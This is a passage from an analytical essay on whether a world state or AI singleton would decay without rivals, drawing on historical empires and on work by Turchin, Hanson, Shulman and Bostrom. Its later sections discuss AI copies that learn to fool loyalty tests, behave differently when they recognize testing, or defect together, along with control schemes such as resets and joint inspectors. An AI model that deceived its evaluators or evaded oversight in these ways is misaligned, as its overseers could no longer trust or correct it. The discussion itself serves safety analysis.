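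Turchin's own work gives little support for the word "rapidly". In the simulation, a region on a frontier takes 22 generations to raise its asabiya from 0.1 to 0.9, and a secure region takes 21 to lose that gain. If the rise represents the three centuries that peoples spent on real frontiers, most of the decline would also take about three centuries. A world empire that began with perfect asabiya would then last roughly 760 years before it dissolved. The calculation is crude, because those three centuries may include delays that had nothing to do with asabiya. But a slow evolutionary mechanism can't easily explain both a slow rise and a sudden collapse.

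A rapid split would have to come from the loss of a shared fear, and Turchin and Gavrilets offer the European Union as an example. They argue that hostility towards the Soviet bloc restrained quarrels among the union's members, and that this restraint disappeared after 1989. As evidence, they cite the members' failure to agree on a common response to the financial crisis. They also blame the union's rapid expansion to 27 members without adding a layer of organization between the members and the centre, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of losing an enemy. The union has since lost Britain and gained Croatia, but it has not broken up.

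The Carolingian empire, which covered much the same territory as the union's six founding members, is a problem for the idea that outside threats hold states together. It fell apart in the ninth century while Norse, Saracen, Magyar and Wendish raiders were attacking it from all sides. It divided first into three kingdoms, then into duchies and then into counties. France alone contained at least 29 independent polities by the end of the century and 55 a hundred years later. Turchin could reply that new asabiya takes centuries to form, and strong states did eventually grow where the raids had been worst. But that reply implies that an outside threat does nothing to save the state facing it at the time.

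Turchin's *Multilevel Selection II* (2026) explains that provinces leave because their rulers want to keep the taxes they collect and stop taking orders from the capital. Large states exist anyway because they are stronger than small ones and tend to defeat them. A province that left a world state would have no foreign conqueror to fear, but it would still have to fear the state it had left. If one of 20 equal provinces rebelled, it would face the other 19. Turchin says that a king can't coerce his dukes if most of them secede together. A world state would therefore be in danger mainly when many provinces rebelled at once.

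Turchin leaves open the possibility of a lasting world state. In *War and Peace and War*, he asks whether people always need an outside enemy to cooperate and whether we could design societies that don't keep losing their asabiya. Turchin and Gavrilets write that "neither history nor evolution is destiny" and allow that some new basis for cooperation could make a world state stable.

His later work suggests that institutions could provide such a basis. According to the Complexity Science Hub's summary of *The Great Holocene Transformation*, competition between societies led them to develop more sophisticated institutions, which enabled larger groups to cooperate. In a 2026 preprint, Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues argue that institutional rules replace personal knowledge once a population is too dense for people to keep track of one another. From this they derive a prediction that a state's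 social complexity should grow with the sixth root of its population, and they report that data on hundreds of states support it. If so, a world of eight billion people would need institutions only about 34% more complex than those of a country of 1.4 billion. Size alone would then be a modest obstacle to a world state, although the people who run its institutions would still need a reason not to exploit them.

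## States that had no strong rival

In Turchin's simulation, an empire with no frontiers loses its solidarity and dissolves. We can ask whether the same happened to several real states that lost their strongest rival or had no strong rival nearby for generations. All of them still dealt with outsiders, such as raiders, trading partners or weaker neighbours, so none was a singleton even on a small scale.

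### Rome after Carthage

Rome destroyed its old enemy Carthage in 146 BCE. Thirteen years later, a group of senators and their followers beat the reforming politician Tiberius Gracchus to death, and the following century brought repeated civil war. The Roman historian Sallust argued in *The War with Jugurtha* that peace had caused this conflict. He claimed that the senate and people governed together with moderation as long as they feared Carthage. Once that fear was gone, he wrote, the nobles abused their position and the people their liberty, and the two parties tore the state apart. In his account, fear of Carthage worked in two of the ways that rivals could sustain cohesion, by uniting the citizens and restraining their leaders.

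Scipio Nasica is said to have foreseen this. Plutarch's *Marcus Cato* describes how Cato kept demanding the destruction of Carthage, while Nasica always replied that Rome should spare it. Plutarch thinks Nasica wanted fear of Carthage to restrain the Roman people like a bridle, because Carthage was too weak to conquer Rome but too strong to despise. But Plutarch was writing about 250 years later, and he says only that this was "probably" Nasica's motive. The Christian bishop Augustine later repeated the claim without the "probably".

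Historians disagree about whether Nasica ever made the argument (Vogel-Weidemann, 1989, *Carthago Delenda Est*). Matthias Gelzer thought that the two men had fundamentally different views of foreign policy, and many scholars agreed. Others doubt that anyone in about 150 BCE would have defended Carthage to keep Rome united. They suspect that a later writer, possibly the Greek philosopher Posidonius, invented the argument after Rome's troubles had begun. An ancient summary of Livy's history gives Nasica a more ordinary objection, that Rome did not yet have a just cause for war. *Metus Hostilis as a Factor of Roman History According to Sallust* (Koutroumpas, 1988) finds the core of the theory in Aristotle, so the Romans may have learned it from Greek philosophy and applied it to their own past.

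Sallust also kept changing his account of when Rome's decline began. Paleo-Paz (2023), in *'Where Civil Blood Makes Civil Hands Unclean'*, compares his three historical works. In the first, the decline starts when the general Sulla returns from the East, some 60 years after the fall of Carthage. In the second, it starts when Carthage falls. In the third, civil conflict has its causes in human nature, and it had already broken out centuries earlier, after the Romans stopped fearing the Etruscans. This last version makes the theory more general, but it contradicts Sallust's earlier claim that Romans lived in harmony until Carthage fell.

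The events don't fit the theory very well either. Carthage had been much weaker since 201 BCE, when Rome forbade it to fight outside its own borders without permission, though Romans could have gone on fearing it. Rome also acquired new enemies. Germanic peoples destroyed two of its armies in 105 BCE. In 88 BCE Sulla marched on Rome because a rival had taken his command in a war against the king of Pontus, so that foreign war gave Roman generals something to fight each other for. Poverty in the countryside and soldiers who relied on their generals for rewards explain the civil wars at least as well as the loss of Carthage.

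Rome also stayed largely united. The republic gave way to emperors, who ruled most of the Mediterranean world for another four centuries. Romans lost much of their political freedom but kept a common state. Evrigenis, whose book on the fear of enemies follows Sallust's idea through Machiavelli and Hobbes to the twentieth century, concludes that political groups cannot last without outside threats. Rome's survival is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, but it doesn't refute it, because Rome still had Parthia and other enemies. It does suggest that a state can lose its most feared rival and survive for centuries.

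### Rot or entrenchment

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a world government might decay from within. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he points out that large computer programs become harder to change as programmers add features, because parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another. Programmers can reorganize an old program for a while, but they almost always end up replacing it. He sees similar rot in legal systems, companies and empires. Weaker outside competition would make the rot worse, because politicians would be freer to fight one another and to engage in rent seeking, the use of political influence to gain income without producing anything.

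Most of Hanson's examples rot even though they have rivals. A company's old software becomes tangled however many competitors there are, and competition helps mainly by letting a newer program replace it. So a singleton might not rot any faster than an ordinary state, but nothing would replace it once it rotted. It could still renew itself, though. Hanson mentions that the emperor Justinian had Roman law reorganized and simplified, and that this code later became a model for much of Europe. He leaves open whether a world government would be more like a single company or an open market, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot.

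Hanson's later post *Dangers of Competent Governance* concerns a different kind of decay. He believes that societies used to compete so much partly because governments were too weak to manage everything, and that this competition eliminated harmful customs. More competent governments could reduce competition, and harmful customs might then accumulate even if the governments stayed honest and efficient. He calls this cultural drift. For example, if having only one child became a mark of respectability everywhere, the population would roughly halve each generation, and there would be no growing society whose customs could spread instead.

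Hanson doesn't think competent government must lead to this outcome. He expects some places to use it for harmful goals and others to use it to reverse cultural drift, and he thinks this variety would be good in the long run. But variety requires several places, and a singleton would have no other, more successful society to copy.

The economist Bryan Caplan worries that a world government would last too long. In a post for Econlib (2005), he asks whether totalitarian states have been short-lived by nature or by luck. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union became much less murderous after Stalin died, as China did after Mao. Caplan therefore thinks a regime's survival depends mainly on succession. He argues that totalitarian states have trouble producing committed successors because they must let future leaders learn from freer countries or fall dangerously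 behind them. A world government would have no such countries to keep up with, so it could raise its future leaders without showing them any alternative.

Three regimes are too few to establish a rule, and only one of them fell to an enemy. North Korea has kept most of its people away from outside influences and has survived two successions, although it has fallen far behind South Korea. This supports Caplan's view that isolation helps such regimes survive, but suggests that they don't need to rule the world to isolate their people. One of his commenters argues that a would-be world dictator would have no foreign enemy, the usual excuse for seizing emergency powers. That might make a dictatorship harder to establish, but the lack of an excuse would matter less once the dictator controlled the police.

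Hanson and Caplan could both be right, because a world government could stagnate and still crush every rebellion. Hanson accepts that a government without outside threats could more easily preserve itself, even if it did harm. He also expects a world government to inspire less loyalty than nations do today, so the first attempt might fail.

### Why officials might keep a state strong

*Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2013) presents a model in which a state can stay strong without any enemies. Its officials care only about their own consumption and would rather buy jewellery than swords. But they need swords to collect the taxes that pay for the jewellery, so they maintain the state's power.

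How much officials can collect depends on what Levine and Modica call exclusivity, the extent to which institutions let them use state power without checks such as courts. If a is the amount of state power, χ is exclusivity and τ measures how effective the methods of tax collection are, the tax rate is t = τχa. Higher taxes make people work less, so what officials have left after paying for state power is

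t(1 − t/(1 − c)) − a

where c reflects how burdensome people find work. The table shows the choices that officials would make if c = 0.2, τ = 4 and state power brought the public no benefit.

| Exclusivity | Tax rate | State power | Left for officials | Value to producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7% | 0.056 | 0.006 | 0.336 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.225 |
| 1.0 | 30% | 0.075 | 0.113 | 0.156 |

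State power is highest in the middle row. In the top row, where courts protect taxpayers well, power brings in little revenue, so officials invest little in it. When there are no checks at all, officials need only a little power to collect a lot of revenue.

Levine and Modica show that conflict between societies tends to favour institutions like those in the middle row. Producers would be better off in the top row, but such a society would usually lose to a stronger one. So rivalry between states need not lead to good government, and in this model it favours taxes that are too high.

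The model treats institutions as fixed in the short run, but the table suggests what officials would do if their last rival disappeared and they could rewrite the rules. They would move to the bottom row, which leaves them more than twice as much for themselves. Producers would lose almost a third of what they had, and the state would lose a quarter of its power. This loss of discipline over leaders would be bad for the public, but the weakened state would still be supreme because it would have no rivals.

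To study how long such states last, Levine and Modica let societies gain and lose land in small pieces. Once one society controls everything, its safety depends on the ratio

(A₀ + P)/A₀

where P is its total power and A₀ is the strength of outsiders whom mountains or seas protect from conquest. Above a certain threshold, each increase in the ratio makes a successful challenge much less likely. Suppose the threshold is 2, the chance of losing a piece of land in any period is one in ten at that ratio, and it falls tenfold with each further point. If outsiders are half as strong as the ruling state, the chance is one in 100. If they are a fifth as strong, it is one in 100,000. As their strength approaches zero, so does the chance.

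The model therefore predicts the opposite of Turchin's. Outsiders weaken the dominant state by making it easier for rebels to succeed, and without outsiders a singleton would be almost perfectly safe. But Levine and Modica partly assume this result. In their model, once the people in a society have settled into stable behaviour, they keep to it for as long as the society has any land, so officials never forget how to run an army and institutions never decay.

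### How long dominant states have lasted

Levine and Modica compared their prediction with history. They call a state hegemonic if it rules a whole region with natural boundaries, such as China between its deserts, jungles and coast. The averages in the last column are calculated from their dates and exclude China's present government because its rule has not ended.

| Region | Period | Time under one state | Breaks | Average unbroken rule |
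|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 221 BCE to 2013 CE | 72% of 2,234 years | 5 | 308 years |
| Egypt | 2686 to 1069 BCE | 87% of 1,617 years | 2 | 471 years |
| Persia | 550 BCE to 651 CE | 84% of 1,201 years | 2 | 337 years |

India and post-Roman Europe were the main exceptions, since each had a single ruler only briefly. Levine and Modica attribute this to outsiders, because England repeatedly supported the weaker side in continental wars and Central Asian armies repeatedly invaded India. They estimate that England's population was about 8% of continental Europe's and Central Asia's about 5% of India's, whereas Mongolia's was less than half a percent of China's. But the Mongols conquered all of China, so population is a poor measure of how dangerous outsiders are.

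The percentages also overstate how long any one government lasted, because they measure how often somebody ruled the whole region and so count the change from the Ming to the Qing dynasty in 1644 as continuous hegemony. By the same dates, the nine completed Chinese dynasties lasted 171 years on average. Similarly, if rebels overthrew a singleton and immediately set up another, the world would still be united, but the original agent and its goals would be gone.

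These states were sometimes unified only in name. Levine and Modica count the Tang dynasty as hegemonic until 906, although many of its military governors had been largely independent since a great rebellion in the 750s. Some of the states also had strong rivals. The Song dynasty made yearly payments to the Liao empire on its northern border from 1005, and Persia fought Rome for centuries. The record is therefore weaker evidence that large states can last without competition than that they can last at all.

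How these periods of rule ended also supports both sides of the argument. Foreign armies caused at least three of the nine breaks. Alexander the Great conquered the first Persian empire, a war with Rome ended the Parthians' dominance, and invaders from Manchuria drove the Song out of northern China. Another break, in Egypt, involved the Hyksos, rulers of foreign origin, though historians debate whether they invaded. The other five had mainly internal causes, as when generals divided the Han empire among themselves around 220. So internal challengers would be a serious danger to a singleton even if officials kept it strong. On the other hand, every broken empire in the Chinese record was eventually followed by another that ruled the whole region.

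Research on the age of states is also mixed. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found in *The vulnerability of aging states* that a premodern state's risk of ending rose over about its first 200 years and then levelled off, and that some states lasted for millennia. The sample contained 324 states from a period of five thousand years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*.

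The early rise in risk is what we would expect if states decay. If they kept decaying, the risk should keep rising, as it does for people, whose risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years. If the risk instead held steady at, say, 0.5% a year, half the states that reached age 200 would survive another 138 years, and one in 150 would survive another thousand. The levelling off doesn't prove that old states stop decaying, since the fragile ones may have disappeared first.

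Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the study, says that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, and that a society's internal condition determines whether they bring it down. That makes it less likely that a state would be safe just because it had lost its foreign enemies. According to a University of Exeter summary, the societies that survived crises and lived much longer had to reinvent themselves. If so, a singleton might have to choose between lasting and keeping its original institutions. Most premodern states had some competition, so researchers would have to compare those with strong neighbours to those without to learn whether rivals slow ageing.

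### After the Cold War

The end of the Cold War is a more recent test because many states faced less danger from abroad. The political scientist Michael Desch argued in *War and Strong States, Peace and Weak States?* (1996) that outside threats make states more cohesive and lead their governments to do more. He expected the safer world to weaken some states, especially those with deep ethnic or regional divisions.

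The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia had broken up by then, so they helped suggest the theory and can't also count as successful predictions. Since 1996, East Timor, Montenegro and South Sudan have become independent, and Kosovo has declared independence with partial recognition. Four separations among roughly 190 states in 30 years is a rate of about one per state every 1,400 years. Belgium, Canada and Spain have stayed together despite strong separatist movements, and Scotland voted in 2014 to remain in the United Kingdom.

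Most divided states have therefore held together better than a simple version of the theory suggests. The four separations don't clearly support it either. South Sudan separated after decades of civil war, and East Timor after an occupation that most Timorese had never accepted. Governments have not consistently shrunk. American federal spending was about a fifth of the economy in 1996, fell for a few years and has been somewhat higher since 2008.

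But the test was short. The United States went to war after the terrorist attacks of 2001, and Russia's invasions of Ukraine revived fears of a major war in Europe. Even in the safest years, governments still had to consider foreign armies and could learn from other countries. If cohesion decays over centuries, as filtering would predict, 30 years would reveal very little.

### Japan under the Tokugawa

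Japan had a much longer period of safety. The Tokugawa family took control after a century of civil war and governed from 1603 to 1868 as shoguns, military rulers who acted in the emperor's name. From the 1630s they limited European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki and banned Japanese people from travelling abroad. No foreign power seriously threatened to conquer the country for the next two centuries.

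Japan's shoguns kept the country united even though about 260 lords ruled their own domains, with their own taxes and soldiers. The shoguns required most of these lords to spend alternate years in the capital, Edo, and to leave their wives and heirs there permanently. A lord who rebelled would have put his family at risk, and the expense of travelling and keeping two households left him less money for war. In the terms used here, this was policing, and it worked without a foreign enemy. After the government suppressed a large uprising in 1638, Japan had no major war until the 1860s.

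The government's competence is harder to judge. Cities and commerce grew, and literacy was high for the time. But the government repeatedly reduced the precious metal in its coins to raise money, and it dealt badly with a famine in the 1830s. In 1837 a former police official in Osaka led a short revolt because he thought officials were letting the poor starve. Military technology also fell far behind Europe's. Japanese armies had used guns on a large scale in the 1570s, yet in the early nineteenth century many soldiers still carried the same basic type. The rulers had little reason to replace these weapons while nobody could exploit the weakness.

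In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Opponents of the shogun accused him of giving in to foreigners and rallied around the emperor, whereas Sumner's principle predicts that an outside danger will unite a country behind its government. The domains of Satsuma and Chōshū bought modern weapons from foreign merchants. Chōshū defeated the shogun's forces in 1866, and his government fell within two years. Japan had held together through two centuries without a serious foreign threat, and the return of one helped to bring down its government within 15 years.

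This is close to what Levine and Modica's model predicts, since outsiders made it easier for rebels to win. It also fits Coser's condition about prior solidarity, since Satsuma and Chōshū had been on the losing side in the war that brought the Tokugawa to power and had kept their own armies ever since.

A singleton would never face a foreign fleet like Perry's, so military backwardness might never endanger it. The greater danger would come from internal groups comparable to the Chōshū domain. Such groups could rearm without foreign merchants if they could make their own weapons. The shoguns controlled domains like Chōshū for more than two centuries by holding their lords' families in Edo, but they let the domains keep the soldiers and revenue that eventually made rebellion possible.

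## Would selection act inside an AI singleton?

Unlike the Tokugawa shoguns, who had to govern domains that already had their own soldiers and revenue, the builders of an AI singleton could decide from the start what its parts could own, remember and copy. These decisions matter because selection works only under certain conditions. If the system didn't meet them, cheating parts could not multiply, whether or not the singleton had rivals.

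### The test for a Darwinian population

A Darwinian population is one whose members vary, pass on their variations and reproduce at different rates because of them. These are the three conditions for selection given earlier, and they come from *The Units of Selection* (1970), by the biologist Richard Lewontin. He thought they could be used to predict change at every level of biological organization, and they don't require the individuals to be alive.

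Lewontin's 1970 version of the conditions for natural selection required parents and offspring to be alike in fitness itself. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that this is too strict. Suppose tall people have more children and pass on their height, but in the next generation height makes no difference to how many children anyone has. The population has become taller even though fitness isn't heritable. Similarly, a type of program that multiplied during one brief shortage of computing power could remain common long after the shortage ended.

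The conditions describe a single round of change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out that the rounds have to repeat before they can explain adaptation. Meeting the conditions also doesn't mean cheaters will spread. Dogs meet all three, but breeders have mostly made them friendlier. So for each singleton design, we need to ask whether its parts vary, whether they pass on their variations, and whether cheating helps them spread.

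| Design | Do parts vary? | Do they pass it on? | Does cheating help them spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed program in many copies | Slightly | No, if every copy comes from one master | No |
| Copies that keep learning | Yes | Only if the singleton copies what they have learned | Only if it improves the results that earn them copies |
| Agents that have budgets and can copy themselves | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless something stops it |

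### One fixed program in many copies

Suppose a singleton keeps one master program, starts a copy for each task, and deletes the copy afterwards. A hardware fault might change one copy so that it takes more than its share of processing time. Like a sterile worker ant that shirks, the faulty copy would waste resources but have no descendants, because the next copy would come from the master.

Copying from the master protects this design more than copying accurately does. Suppose one copying in a million introduces an error. If the singleton always copied its most recent copy, the chance of at least one error after a million rounds would be 63%, and every later copy would inherit it. If it always copied the master, the millionth copy would be as reliable as the first. The fungus colonies described earlier also began with identical parts, but their nuclei descended from other nuclei, so a cheating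 mutation could spread.

If the copies can leave notes for one another in a shared memory, selection might still act on the notes even though the program never changes, because the notes could form a Darwinian population. Suppose a note contains an instruction to repeat it elsewhere, 20 copies read it before someone deletes it, and one reader in ten obeys. Each note then produces two more on average, so the notes multiply. If the singleton cleared its memory often enough that only five copies read each note, each would produce only half a new note on average, and the instruction would die out.

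### Copies that keep learning

Copies of an AI that learn from experience will diverge. One that has managed a power grid for ten years will know different things from one that has settled legal disputes, and it may also have different goals. In the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson argues that when the parts of a large system adapt to their own circumstances, their values may also evolve separately. He adds that finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

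A singleton could prevent these differences from accumulating by periodically replacing each copy with a new one from the master. But this would throw away ten years of knowledge about the power grid. If it made new copies from the experienced one instead, they would inherit whatever else that copy had picked up.

Hanson was replying to Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). A whole brain emulation, which Bostrom calls an upload, is a copy of a human mind that runs on a computer. Shulman uses "superorganisms" to mean groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. One of their advantages is that they could improve quickly by educating thousands or millions of copies in different ways, testing them, building the next generation from the best and deleting the rest.

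That procedure meets all of Lewontin's conditions, and it could breed cheaters fast. Suppose 1,000 of a million copies have learned to fool the test and therefore outscore the honest ones. The group keeps the top 10,000 and makes 100 copies of each. Those that fool the test now make up 10% of the population, or 100,000 copies. They fill all 10,000 places in the next round, so no honest copies are left after two rounds. This is much faster than the selection in the experiments on amoebae or fungi.

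The result depends on what the tests reward. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make this point about AI in general in *The Selfish Machine*, where they distinguish blind selection from domestication, which they define by control over reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. A singleton that decided which of its copies to multiply would be domesticating them, and it could breed for loyalty as well as skill. Shulman suggests checking loyalty with staged situations and direct inspection of the software. These checks would help only if they could catch the copies that fooled the first test.

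A singleton could avoid this danger by refusing to copy anything that had learned. Hanson objects that this would greatly reduce innovation, because the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. That could be fatal to a company with competitors, but a singleton could accept it because nobody would overtake it. Shulman similarly warns that intense competition could force emulations to adopt changes that raise productivity but risk insanity or altered values. In this respect, having no rivals would make it easier for a singleton to stay united, though it would stagnate somewhat.

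### Agents with budgets that can copy themselves

In the third design, the singleton is an institution of many agents. Each has an account, buys its own computing power and may spend what is left on copying itself. An agent that neglected its duties and spent the money on copying would leave more descendants, and they would probably neglect their duties too. If agents copied themselves once a day, a type with a 1% advantage would grow from one in a million to half the population in under four years.

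Godfrey-Smith also developed the method that *The Selfish Machine* uses to compare clear cases of Darwinian evolution with marginal ones. He considers, among other things, how faithfully parents' traits reach their offspring and how smoothly fitness changes when a trait changes slightly. Empires are a marginal case, because they compete but rarely produce anything like offspring. Software agents that copied themselves would pass on their traits almost perfectly, which would make them a much clearer case than the empires in Turchin's theory.

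However, selection among such agents need not favour selfish individuals. Shulman expects that in a free market, emulations would multiply until their wages barely covered the cost of running them. A lineage with even a slight advantage could then outbid the others for computers. He thinks the winners would be lineages whose members were willing to die for one another, because these lineages could delete tired or unproductive members without resistance.

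If he is right, competition inside this kind of singleton would produce very cohesive clans. The singleton might then be more likely to split than to decay through individual cheating. Such clans might also fear war less. Shulman imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy but brings retaliation that kills 90% of the attackers. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, whereas a clan of copies could replace its losses and might regard them as routine.

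Bostrom suggests that a singleton could change which traits help its inhabitants multiply. For instance, it could charge agents more for copying themselves than they gained by neglecting their duties. The agency that collected the charge would have to be reliable, so it could consist of fixed copies with no budgets of their own, who would gain nothing by letting clans avoid payment. A singleton could therefore let its inhabitants evolve a good deal while preventing its police from evolving.

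### Which design today's systems resemble

Today's large AI models mostly resemble the fixed program. A company trains a model and runs the same weights, the numbers produced by training, for all its users. Conversations don't normally change the weights, so a copy that behaves strangely in one conversation doesn't pass that behavior on to later copies.

Companies seldom publish how many copies they run, but we can roughly estimate the scale. A service that answered a billion requests a day, each taking ten seconds, would be working on about 116,000 requests at any moment. It would need fewer loaded copies than that, because one copy can handle many requests at once. We can't infer much about selection from either number, because a million copies of one master offer less to select among than ten copies that learn and reproduce.

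Some of today's systems have features of the other designs. Many can save notes and read them later, so their behaviour can change even if their weights do not. Developers also train new models partly on text that older ones wrote, so traits can pass from one generation to the next.

The clearest Darwinian population today is made up of lines of models. *The Selfish Machine* discusses an argument by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, that these lines already meet Lewontin's conditions. Models differ between companies, each company's new models descend from its old ones, and unsuccessful models disappear from the market. Hendrycks expects companies and armies to adopt whichever agents beat their rivals, and he thinks such agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. Boudry and Friederich reply that customers want safe products and that even hostile governments have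 no use for a weapon that might turn on its owner.

Aviation is one of their examples, since airlines compete fiercely and flying has become much safer. But passengers hear about crashes, whereas buyers may not notice when an AI system deceives them. Boudry wrote in February 2025 that people still decided which systems to develop and release. That protection weakens as AI systems do more of the work of designing and judging their successors, and they would do all of it in a singleton that no longer answered to people.

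Both sides also discuss a world with competing developers. A singleton would end that competition and the pressure that Hendrycks fears. Any selection that continued would be among the systems that the singleton allowed to copy themselves.

### The case for lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which an agent's goals or institutions stay fixed for a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make extreme forms of lock-in possible. Assadi defines AGI as AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people. Finnveden and colleagues claim that AGI could perfectly preserve detailed specifications of many kinds of values, and that institutions built on it could pursue those values for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions.

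The argument that an AI singleton could preserve its values starts with storage. According to Formation Research, a group that studies the risks of lock-in, the argument is that AGI would make it possible to record complex values in digital form, error correction would keep the record accurate, and copies in many places would protect it against large accidents. Formation Research accepts this argument and contrasts digital rulers with the leaders of North Korea. Each succession there changed the regime slightly because the new leader had a different personality, state of health and level of competence.

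A record is useful only if someone acts on it, and Shulman's copied minds could do that. A government could save one emulation whose loyalty it had tested exhaustively and run billions of copies as its soldiers, officials and police. After a short period of work, it would replace each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state, before experience could change the copy's views. Shulman thinks there could be enough copies to assign one to everyone else. They could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny equally well.

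The copies would have to accept deletion, and Shulman thinks many might, because people already disagree about what it takes to survive. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might think being replaced by a copy made last night is no worse than forgetting an evening. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to die for it many times if other copies could continue her life's projects.

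The method also wouldn't require one lineage to conquer all the others. Two governments that distrusted each other could set up joint inspection teams with copies from both sides, and any member could raise the alarm independently. The teams' messages would be short and public, so it would be hard to hide codes in them, and regular resets would stop the inspectors from carrying secrets home. Shulman thinks many superorganisms could combine in this way to form a singleton. His *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), a talk at Oxford, extended his analysis of copied minds to intelligent software in general, so the analysis doesn't depend on anyone learning to emulate a brain.

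Bostrom thought that security technologies such as surveillance and mind control might make a singleton perpetually stable. Shulman's police would provide surveillance, and resetting them would be a mild form of mind control.

Together, these proposals describe a singleton that is close to the fixed program. If its important parts all come from one saved state and never last long enough to change, there is little variation among them and no way to pass it on. The argument that cheaters would multiply inside a singleton without rivals then fails, because it depends on a Darwinian population, which this singleton would not contain.

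But Finnveden and colleagues make an exception for worldwide catastrophes and intelligent action, which could still disrupt an institution's stability. An official who deliberately altered the stored goals would be taking intelligent action, so storing the goals accurately doesn't guarantee that the institution's own members won't undermine it.

### How far error correction goes

The simplest kind of error correction keeps three copies of a file, compares them regularly and restores any copy that differs from the other two. Suppose each copy has an independent probability p of becoming corrupted between checks. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are corrupted. The probability of that is 3p² − 2p³, the formula used earlier for newcomers who copy the majority of three people, which is about three in a trillion if p is one in a million. The probability of a wrong majority is at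 most this, since two corrupted copies form a majority only if they contain the same error.

The table shows the average time until failure with hourly checks. The last column also includes a one-in-a-billion chance each hour of a shared fault that corrupts every copy in the same way.

| Number of copies | Independent faults only | With a rare shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 years | 114 years |
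| 3 | 38 million years | 114,000 years |
| 5 | 11 trillion years | 114,000 years |

If faults are independent, five copies are enough to reach the trillions of years that Finnveden and colleagues consider plausible. With the shared fault, going from three copies to five gains almost nothing. Shared faults could come from a bug in software all the copies use, or from an intruder who finds a weakness in one copy and exploits it in all. Running the copies on different hardware and software would help, but the people or programs maintaining the different systems would need to agree on what counted as an error.

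Copied minds have the same weakness. If a saved emulation would disobey its orders in some rare situation that its examiners never tested, so would all its copies. A billion police officers could then change sides on the same day, even though no cheater had multiplied. Error correction would preserve such flaws along with everything else, so an AI whose training had given it slightly wrong goals would keep those goals indefinitely.

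Preserving a goal exactly also doesn't determine how anyone will interpret it in new circumstances. Suppose a singleton's founders stored the goal of protecting all people equally, and a thousand years later it contains ten billion humans and a trillion emulations. Almost all its resources should go to the emulations if they count as people, but none need to if they don't. Two honest officials could read the same intact file and disagree completely about what to do.

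A defender of lock-in can reply that the singleton should store the founders' minds as well as their words, so that it could restart a founder whenever a hard case arose and ask what they had meant. This is a good reply because it also works for goals that nobody could write down. But the founder would need to learn a lot about the new world before answering, and whoever taught them could influence the answer. Running a thousand copies of the founder and teaching each one differently would show how much the teaching mattered. If 990 gave the same answer, the singleton could be fairly confident about what the founder would think, but an even split would leave the question unsettled.

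Learning causes a similar problem in everyday work. Programs often detect errors with a checksum, a short number computed from a file that almost always changes if the file does. The singleton could use checksums to detect that a copy has changed, but not to tell whether the copy has learned something useful or acquired a new goal. Hanson thinks Shulman treats a mind's values as something like a small separate file, and doubts that large minds are built that way. If values are separate, the singleton can protect them with checksums and let everything else learn. If they are mixed with the rest of the mind, it would have to forbid learning or judge each copy by its behaviour.

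Judging by behaviour is much less precise. If a copy passes 1,000 staged tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a copy that made a million decisions a year would make 3,000 bad ones. A copy might also behave differently if it recognized the tests.

Shulman's own scheme allows this kind of change. If a job requires more learning than fits in one short session, he suggests saving the emulation after it has learned and making copies from that new state. Some copies would then descend from other copies rather than directly from the master. The singleton could limit the number of successive saves, for example by returning to the master after every tenth, but new copies would have to relearn everything each time.

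### Who keeps paying for the checks

Checking also uses resources. Suppose officials start checking the three copies about every six weeks instead of every hour, which makes corruption between checks 1,000 times as likely. The average time to failure drops from 38 million years to 38,000. The chance of failure within a century rises from one in 380,000 to one in 380, so the official who makes the cut will almost certainly never see any harm. Evolved policing tends to decay when cheaters become rare, and officials trying to save money could weaken these checks in the same way.

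The main difference between a singleton and a colony of ants or fungi is that a singleton could understand the selection acting inside it and prepare for cheaters before any exist. An agent that wants some outcome has a reason to protect its current goals, because a later version with other goals would stop pursuing that outcome. It can therefore maintain safeguards it expects to need, even if no rival has ever punished it for neglecting them.

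People sometimes guard against rare disasters without having watched less careful rivals fail. After a storm in 1953 flooded the southwest of the Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people, the Dutch built barriers against storms that they expected less than once in a thousand years, and they still pay for them. But they had just suffered a disaster, and many of the taxpayers who fund the barriers live below sea level. A singleton would have to protect itself against a kind of failure that had never happened to it, or perhaps to anyone.

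So foresight can replace selection as long as something maintains the foresight. The ability to predict distant dangers would probably last, like the ground squirrels' ability to recognize rattlesnakes, because a singleton would also need it to run power stations and prepare for asteroids. The motive to use this ability on the singleton's own safeguards is easier to lose. Planners could still forecast well but come to care more about their department's budget than about the founders' goals.

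The singleton could protect the motive as it would its other goals, by restarting its planners from a saved state. Planners that were restarted often would keep the founders' concern about drift, but they would know only the dangers the founders had imagined. If they kept learning instead, they could discover new dangers, but their motives could change. As a compromise, the singleton could let learning planners propose changes and require newly restarted planners to approve them. The restarted planners would then depend on the learning planners to explain the proposals.

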